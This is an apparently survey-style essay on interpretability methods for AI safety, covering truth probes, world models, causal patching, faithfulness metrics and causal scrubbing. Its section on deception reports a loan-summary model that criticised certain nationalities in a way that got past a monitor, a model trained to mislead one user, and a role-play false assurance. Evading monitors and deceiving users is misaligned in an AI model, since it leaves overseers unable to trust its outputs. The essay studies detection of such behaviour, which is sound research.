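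**Coherence.** If the probe marks a sentence as true, it should mark the negation as false and give the same reading for a paraphrase. It should mark "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true only if it marks both parts as true. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probe should mark exactly one of the two as true. Coherence alone is weak evidence. In *JevBench* (2026), a benchmark for the consistency of probability judgements, a reference model that gives every answer the same probability scores about 89% for coherence, with accuracy no better than chance. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that checking statements two at a time isn't enough. Any two of "it is raining", "it is cold" and "it is not both raining and cold"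 can be true together, but all three can't.

**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Otherwise nobody can use it where the answer is unknown, which is where it would be most useful. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about the same cities. Newer probes do better. *Social Priors* (2026) used a method that separates a general truth direction from one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Its probe, fitted once on Qwen3-32B, separated true from false perfectly within both positive and negated statements. On 200 new statements in each of 15 models, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the median probe reading caught only half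 of the cases it should have.

The **use** condition requires a model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend the newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. A probe alone can't provide this evidence because it only shows a correlation. Even an intervention can be hard to interpret, because true beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform people or to mislead them.

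A probe can do well on the first three conditions and still be measuring the wrong thing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. It did rule out the possibility that the probes simply measured whether a claim was once widely accepted. The direction that separated claims people believed in some past era from claims they rejected was almost at right angles to the truth direction.

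The same conditions apply to the claim that "the model believes it is being tested". The probe for test recognition described earlier was only modestly accurate, though the steering results are some evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. Before calling this a belief, one would also want the probe's reading to reverse when the prompt includes a credible statement that the user is real, and the probe to work on coding tasks as well as chat.

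### Othello boards and taxi routes

Researchers often say that a model has a "world model", meaning an internal representation of the situation it is dealing with. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes in detail what researchers found inside the model.

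Othello is a demanding test because one move can flip many discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square. Li's team withheld from training every game that began with a certain opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in them. They then trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the activations. Linear probes did badly when trained to classify discs as black or white, but more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes work almost perfectly when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move.

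Both teams also changed the representation by flipping or erasing a disc in the activations. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. This is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the board, so it meets something like the "use" condition.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a stricter definition, under which a model recovers a world only if the sequences it can produce from any situation are exactly the ones that the rules allow. Perfect prediction of the next step would guarantee this, but nearly perfect prediction doesn't. They illustrate the problem with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. When the columns are 1,000 rows tall, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes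 a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same situation and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different situations and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible in only one of them.

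They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. But the street map the team reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when the team added detours. The same tests showed that models trained on Othello were also far from recovering the full rules of the game.

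These findings are compatible with the Othello interventions. A model can keep track of the board and use that record to choose its next move, yet still have an incoherent grasp of what follows from it. Saying that a model "has a world model" could refer to either the record or the grasp. In the taxi case, the internal evidence made the model look better than its behaviour did, and a behavioural test exposed the problem. A safety team that relies on a model's knowledge of its surroundings should say whether "knowledge" means a readable representation or reliable behaviour after a detour.

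### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that asking whether language models understand, yes or no, is the wrong question. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
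- Understanding of the state of the world connects concepts into facts, such as where the bridge is, and can involve keeping track of changes, as Othello-GPT does.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. Their main example is the network that adds numbers on a circle.

Each level requires different internal evidence, so the word no longer has to apply to a model as a whole. A sceptic could object that a system doesn't necessarily represent everything that can be read off it. Jet streams can be recovered from a climate simulation that has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the simulation understands them. Beckmann and Queloz answer that Othello-GPT's board is readable in a simple linear form, that its arrangement resembles the real grid and, most importantly, that changing it changes the model's moves. The resemblance to the grid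 is the weakest of these points because, as they concede, a similar but fainter pattern appeared in a control with random inputs, so the probing method may have produced part of it.

They also describe models as a "motley mix" in which good mechanisms work alongside memorised answers and crude shortcuts. Othello-GPT itself has rules that apply only when someone plays a particular square, and neurons that track how late in the game it is. In one study of logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that correctly processed an argument's form, but mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override that circuit. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises about apples being institutions. Finding the sound mechanism was therefore not enough to predict the model's answer.

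A model's memorisation can be partly separated from its reasoning. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz discuss, removed the components of a model that matter only for a few specific inputs. This suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer from a supplied text. Removing these components is a rough way to test how much of a real model resembles Block's machine.

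### Why deception is hard to label

Deception matters most for safety and is the hardest of these words to define. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. To test whether a probe detects it, researchers need transcripts they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such transcripts, because the label depends on what the model believes and wants.

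It can be hard to tell a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether it stops whining when the owner is obviously sceptical. Some researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, which is probably more like a reflex. Another model, which summarised loan applications, learned to describe people of certain nationalities more critically, and this got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model may have planned to hide the information, or it may have picked up a habit of phrasing. A probe that detects strategies might miss reflexes, and vice versa.

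Role-play creates a different problem, because an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to anyone. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him they were, with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, and MASK counts this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, a very common answer was an AI safety researcher.

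A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it said that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues think this is better described as a sincere mistake. But when the model was playing the MASK characters, it almost always gave its real identity again once it was told that it could stop role-playing.

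They consider several ways around these problems:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive. They would still have to establish what it believes.
- They could use the model's written reasoning to label the examples. This works when the model writes down its plan, but a detector built this way may only recognise plans that a model writes down.
- They could train a false belief into a model, but they would then have to check that the model really holds it.
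- They could study agents doing real work, whose actions can contradict their words. Smith and colleagues find this promising, although such behaviour can have many innocent explanations.

A probe trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, but nobody can show that it does without good examples of strategic lies.

Their view of belief also differs from the one Herrmann and Levinstein use. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. On this view, an internal representation may be enough for belief, but it isn't required. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to expose an attack by another. The program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each one by searching through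 possible moves afresh. Block's machine is an extreme case. Its stored replies could include lies, and it would store them in the same way as the rest. So unless deception has to leave a common trace inside a model, a probe that finds no sign of deception doesn't support the claim that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

### Human words for unfamiliar mechanisms

A more general objection is that all these words describe people, so researchers who use them will find human traits in systems that may not have them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming by AI models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It finds some of the same methodological errors in both, and notes that both subjects invite motivated reasoning. It doesn't argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

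In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that humans and machines have different concepts and that researchers should invent new words for them. To demonstrate this, they taught a model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. These words are useful for controlling a model's output, but they fall far short of a vocabulary for deception.

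The objection is strongest against people who use a word without saying what would show that it doesn't apply. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representation that meets their conditions for belief, and say that in that case it wouldn't be very helpful to talk about a model's beliefs. Using a human word also doesn't commit anyone to a human mechanism. Block's argument excludes only one kind of processing from counting as intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but process information quite differently, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

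A safety team can often replace a word like "recognises" with a definition it can test, and so avoid deciding whether the model recognises anything in the way a person does. "The model recognises a test" could mean that a particular signal inside the model is high on tests and low in ordinary use, that this pattern holds when someone rewords the prompt or changes the subject, and that changing the signal changes how the model acts. The claim is false if the signal only tracks exam-style formatting, or if the model behaves the same whatever the signal's level.

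## Showing that an internal component causes a behaviour

If "the model recognises a test" partly means that an internal signal changes how the model acts, researchers have to change the signal and observe how the model's behaviour responds, because watching the signal alone cannot establish that it has this effect. The result can depend a great deal on how they change the signal.

### Three levels of causal question

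The three levels that Joshi and colleagues use to sort claims come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a model that refuses harmful requests, they look like this:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. |
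| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

A probe can predict refusals from a layer that has no influence on them. Suppose an early layer detects that a request is about weapons, and that this both shifts the activations at layer 20 and triggers a refusal through a path that bypasses layer 20. A probe at layer 20 would then be accurate, but changing layer 20 would not affect the refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property was not correlated with the property's importance for the model's task.

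To rule this out, a researcher sets the activations h to a chosen value h̃, which Pearl writes as do(h := h̃), and compares the refusal rates:

p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(refusal)

If the refusal rates differ, the layer can influence refusal. But the comparison covers only the prompts and values tested, and other layers might be able to produce the same effect.

Incident investigations usually raise counterfactual questions, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if one thing had been different. In medicine, nobody can answer such questions directly, because a patient who recovered after taking a drug can't go back and not take it. Pearl's procedure has three steps: infer the unobserved conditions of the actual case, make the change, and work out what would have followed. According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary patching only makes the change.

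This may not matter much for a neural network, because anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with all the randomness fixed, which leaves very little to infer. Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question when patching gives the counterfactual answer. A rerun seems to be enough for a claim about one particular set of activation values, but it isn't enough for a claim like "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because many different changes to the activations could count as recognition, and they may not all lead to a refusal.

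### Whether published claims match their evidence

In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues reported that 53.5% of published claims were worded more strongly than their evidence supported, but this share depends heavily on the annotator. The 53.5% came from Claude Opus 4.5, working interactively with some human oversight. The team then gave seven models the same 186 claims, the same codebook and a fixed prompt. The share was 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 as the annotator, 65.6% with Mistral Large and only 41.9% with Opus 4.5 itself. For just under half of the claims, all seven models gave the same answer on whether the wording was too strong.

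Part of the trouble is that the codebook and the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers classify the verb "encodes" differently. The codebook puts it at the counterfactual level, so the sentence "the model encodes plurality" in a probing paper goes two levels beyond the evidence. The checklist puts "X encodes Y" at the level of association, so the same evidence would support the sentence. The codebook also treats "may encode" as "encodes" and records the hedge only as a lower confidence score.

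Joshi and colleagues say that the rate is not evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, and it would be a mistake to use it as an error rate for the field. It does suggest that readers of a safety case should check which experiment supports each verb rather than rely on the verb itself.

### Controls for probes

A powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

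For comparison they made a control task. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the same set of 45 and keeps it, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help here, and a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

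A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo because the probe did almost as well on meaningless labels. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

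The control can also change which layer looks more important. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that this may explain its small lead in accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control score doesn't measure the probe alone. The activations may already contain much of what the control task requires, such as the identity of each word. The paper tested a different probing method, which reached 74.48% on a control task of this kind. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other results in the paper suggested the opposite. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes, and say that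 when it is low, one can't tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

Random-label controls detect memorisation, but a probe can also pick up something that merely correlates with the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for one such confounder, a state's position in the model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from that reasoning will succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

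A team with a test-recognition probe could do the same with formatting. It would shuffle the labels "test" and "ordinary use" among prompts with the same format, train a second probe on the shuffled labels, and compare the two probes. If every test in the data looks like an exam and every ordinary prompt looks like a chat, the shuffle changes nothing and the difference is zero, as it should be, because the team can't use such data to tell recognition from formatting.

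### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers in image recognition had already tested explanation methods on random networks, as Méloux and colleagues advise. They were testing saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that such a map should depend on what the classifier has learned. In the simplest model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the explanation is the pair of weights, so changing the weights must change the explanation. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps from before and after. According to a later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the weights or the training data.

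The result of this check also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for a trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random one. A method can therefore fail the check because the test images leave little room for its maps to differ.

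Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then shown passages with some words marked, and was scored on how well it could use the label to judge whether those words activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models. A control that replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time scored close to chance.

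Features from a random network can score well on labelling because the network still passes its input along in scrambled form, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to label correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. The average labelling score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models.

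In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that causal tests do better than labels. They fixed part of an autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest on activations from real language models. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On causal editing, which measures whether changing a feature produces a targeted change in the model's output, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

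The handicapped versions weren't entirely random. In one, each direction could move up to about 37° from its starting point, which leaves room for some learning. But the team also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were common and others rare, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A dangerous mechanism would probably be active only rarely, so an autoencoder could miss it.

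A score from a trained network therefore has to be compared with the score from a random one. Some tests do show a difference. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on transformers trained on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They think this may be because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, don't show up in the input the way distinctive words do in text.

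### Necessity, sufficiency and a circuit for choosing names

Once a component passes these checks, researchers still need to test whether it is sufficient for the behaviour and whether it is necessary. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, or returns when researchers restore only that component. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. If either of two switches can turn on a light, for example, each switch is sufficient and neither is necessary.

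The most studied example in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which analysed how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, tiny by current standards. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the answer is a single token, which is easy to score.

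A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it turns these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". They then worked backwards from the output, patching the route from one head to another, and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. Its three main groups work roughly as follows:

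1. Some heads notice that "John" has appeared before.
2. Others use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. The "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

To test the circuit, they ablated the other heads, replacing each one's activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The usual measure is the normalised faithfulness score:

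faithfulness = 100% × [F(right) − F(wrong)] / [M(right) − M(wrong)]

M(right) and M(wrong) are the full model's logits for the two names, and F(right) and F(wrong) are the logits when only the circuit is intact. A score of 100% means the circuit alone produces the same logit difference as the full model, and a negative score means it gives the wrong name the higher logit. The difference was 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 with only the circuit intact, so the score is 3.10/3.56, or 87%.

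This is good evidence that the 26 heads are sufficient when the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers, are left in place. Wang and colleagues didn't alter those layers, and the model couldn't do the task when all of them after the first were removed.

Necessity was harder to show. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this work took over. They called these heads backup name movers and added them to the circuit. The same could easily happen in a safety investigation. If a team ablates a test-recognition direction and the model behaves as before, the direction may be irrelevant, or other components may have taken over its role.

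Backups also mean that a circuit can get a high faithfulness score and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one. Either circuit alone scores 100%. To check for such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and tested whether the two still performed alike. They did for random sets and for whole groups of heads, such as the name movers. But when the team searched for the sets that would make the results differ most, it found one with a difference of 3.09, which is large given that the full model scores 3.56 with nothing removed.

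A simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and certain heads that work against the right answer fell short of the full model by only 0.1. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit by this measure, even though it was less complete.

The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make it prefer the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong preferences from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the rate with an extra mention of John was 0.4%. Checking every step of the proposed algorithm requires other methods, such as causal scrubbing and interchange interventions.

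### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit again with small changes to the method. They had compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Several choices moved the score:

- Wang and colleagues ablated a head's output for every later component that uses it. Ablating only particular connections gave much higher scores.
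- Using activations from another sentence instead of an average gave lower scores.
- Ablating heads at every token position, rather than sparing the positions where the circuit uses them, also lowered the score.
- The score was higher when the sentence named John before Mary, and it rose with the number of sentences that went into the average.

The version that best matches the original hypothesis, which specifies connections as well as token positions, produced the most awkward result. Its median score was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

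The score even depends on how it is averaged. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives lower scores on their data. Their circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts, where scores varied widely and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

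Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what the score measures. Setting a component's activation to zero removes all the information it carries. Replacing the activation with an average, or with one from a similar sentence, removes only the information that varies between sentences and keeps what they have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next.

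Whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on how researchers intervene on it. In one small transformer, built directly from a known program so that its true workings were not in doubt, one connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Swapping in an activation from another input changed nothing, which implied that the connection wasn't part of the circuit, but zeroing it destroyed information the program needed, which implied that it was. Automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network because researchers had used swapping to find the circuit and zeroing to define the right answer. When they used swapping for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

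For a claim about test recognition, swapping in activations from a matched ordinary prompt is probably the better choice, because it leaves the rest of the task intact. The team should choose the method before it sees the scores, so that it can't try several and report the one that suits it. Miller and colleagues also recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average, and this check matters more for safety than for a study of names.

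### When patching opens a dormant route

Researchers often patch a single direction within a layer rather than a whole component, because features are thought to be directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such patching can make a direction look like the cause of a behaviour when the model normally uses a different direction.

Their small example has three hidden units, a, b and c, and the output is 2b + c. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), so the output is x and comes entirely from c. Unit a also carries x, but the output doesn't depend on it. Unit b could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

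Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes a and b, and patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

1. The units are (1, 0, 1) in the original run and (5, 0, 5) in the other.
2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, entirely because of a.
3. Patching adds this difference along v, which amounts to adding (2, 2, 0). The units become (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patched run gives exactly the output for input 5, as if v carried the input. But c still has the value 1, and the effect came through b, which is zero in every normal run.

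Ablation is just as misleading here. Removing v from a normal run turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0. So v appears both sufficient and necessary. A probe along v would also recover the input perfectly, because of a.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this is likely to happen in real models, especially in MLP layers. Many directions in an MLP layer have no effect on its output, and a search method that selects for any change in the final answer can combine one of these with a dormant direction. In GPT-2 small, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that the layer played a negligible role. Makelov and colleagues consider patching in the residual stream less prone to this problem, and they found a direction there that held up under further tests.

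Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They point out that the small network can also be described as computing x − x + x, where v contributes x, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and c contributes x. Makelov and colleagues had considered a similar description and thought it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly.

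Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and patches along the remainder. They applied it to c, the unit that actually causes the behaviour. Some combinations of b and c cancel in the output, so the test removes part of c as well. The patched output then reaches only 1.8, 20% of the way to the full value of 5, so the test would reject a sound direction. But they also note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder to length one. Because this network's output is a single number, rescaling brings the output back to 5 for both c and the illusory v, so the example is too simple to show whether the test works.

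Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiments on GPT-2 small is stronger. Patching the MLP directions produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They often see success rates around 85% in their own work, and they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues relied on how far the patch shifted the logits, which can change a lot without changing the answer.

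The arithmetic shows that the problem is possible, but the evidence that it is common in real models is weaker. For a safety claim, the possibility is enough to justify a check, because the claim depends on the route the model uses when nobody is intervening. Suppose a team had found v and used it to monitor the small network, so that the monitor was in fact reading a. Further training that changed a would change the reading but not the behaviour, and training that changed c would change the behaviour but not the reading. Patching the units one at a time would reveal this, because patching a or b alone has no effect, while patching c alone changes the output from 1 to 5.

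## Testing a complete proposed algorithm against the network

A full explanation of a behaviour describes the steps that produce it as well as the units that carry it. For example, someone might claim that a model counts signs that it is being tested and answers carefully when it finds at least three. If the claim is right, it predicts what will happen when researchers interfere with each step, and they can check those predictions in several ways.

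### Adding three digits in two steps

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate their method with a network that adds three digits. The proposed algorithm adds the first two digits to get a subtotal S, then adds the third. The hypothesis is that the network stores S at a particular location L. To test it, researchers make the same change to the algorithm and to the network, which is known as an interchange intervention:

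1. Give the algorithm the digits 1, 2 and 3. S is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. Replace S with its value for the digits 4, 5 and 6, which is 9. The algorithm now answers 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and save the activations at L.
4. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but put the saved activations in at L. If L holds S, the network should also answer 12.

Other answers would count against the hypothesis. If L held only the first digit, the network would answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L held the total of all three digits and the output came from L, the answer would be 15.

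There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs. If the network and the algorithm give the same output for every pair, and for the corresponding swaps for the third digit, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The match is usually only partial, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the outputs match.

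A proposed algorithm can agree with the network on some swaps even if it is wrong. The two subtotals are equal in 6.7% of the pairs, and in those pairs the swap shouldn't change the output, so even a location that has no effect on the output would score 6.7%. With only two possible outputs, such as refusing and complying, unrelated procedures could easily agree half the time, so a score of 70% would be much weaker evidence than it is for sums.

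Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences containing words like "every" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and it partly followed the step-by-step logic used to generate the correct answers. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure. Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* describes a similar test on the language model Alpaca, which had to decide whether a price lay between two limits. The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve this task perfectly, so they could not have determined from the model's answers alone which one it used.

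A low score is harder to interpret because researchers have to guess where the network stores each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that if they guess wrong, they may miss a structure that is there.

For the model that supposedly counts signs of a test, a team could take a prompt with one sign and swap in the count from a prompt with four. If the proposed algorithm is right, the model should become careful. Swapping in the count from a prompt with two signs should have no effect, since two is below the threshold. The second swap tests for the threshold, because a model that became more careful with every sign would respond to it.

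### Swapping everything at once

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced a more demanding test in *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. An interchange intervention checks that a change to the network has the predicted effect. In a single run, causal scrubbing makes every change that should have no effect if the explanation is right, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

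The researchers first draw the explanation as a graph, with a node for each step, and match each node to a part of the network. In their small example, the network receives three numbers. Part A supposedly checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether at least one of them passed. The third number and a further part, C, supposedly don't matter. The procedure goes like this:

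1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The network's final output will be scored against the right answer for this input.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part in the explanation, pick another input at random that gives the same result at that step. Part A can use its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. Part B can't use that input, because 0 is not, but it could use (1, 9, 2).
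3. For each part that the explanation leaves out, such as C, use any input at all.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each part, until every path reaches an input.
5. Run the network with this mixture, and average the loss over many such runs.

The researchers scale the result so that 100% is the intact network's loss. For their first test case, 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

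That test case was a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, although it has two brackets of each kind. The explanation involved three attention heads. Two supposedly checked that the string had equally many opening and closing brackets, and the third checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. This explanation recovered 88% of the performance even though it left out a condition. The figure rose to 93% when the team added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket.

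The team then specified how the heads get their information, which allowed more swaps and made the test harder. The score fell to 88% with these details for the first two heads, 84% with details for only the third, and 72% with details for all three.

Despite the 72% recovery, the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the intact network. Someone who ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the true share in the data, would have had a loss of only 0.57. The scrubbed network still classified 82% of the strings correctly, but its loss was so high because it was extremely confident when it was wrong.

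The other test case was induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After "Mr. Dursley" and then "Mrs. Durs", an induction head looks back to what followed "Durs" the first time and predicts "ley". The standard explanation consists of three claims about these heads: where they get the text they copy, the pattern they search for, and the labels they search through. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that these claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the heads' contribution when tested one at a time, and 35% when tested together.

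The team raised this to 86% by adding details, such as that the heads compare three consecutive tokens rather than one. A vaguer version of the explanation recovered 91%. A higher score can therefore mean that an explanation is more accurate or that it is less specific.

Nobody knows what score is good enough. A member of the team later said of these percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the project, said in a review of it that the explanations scored badly because they were unimpressive, and that the results led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. However, when a researcher applied a version of the method to the networks that do modular addition, the published explanation held up quite well.

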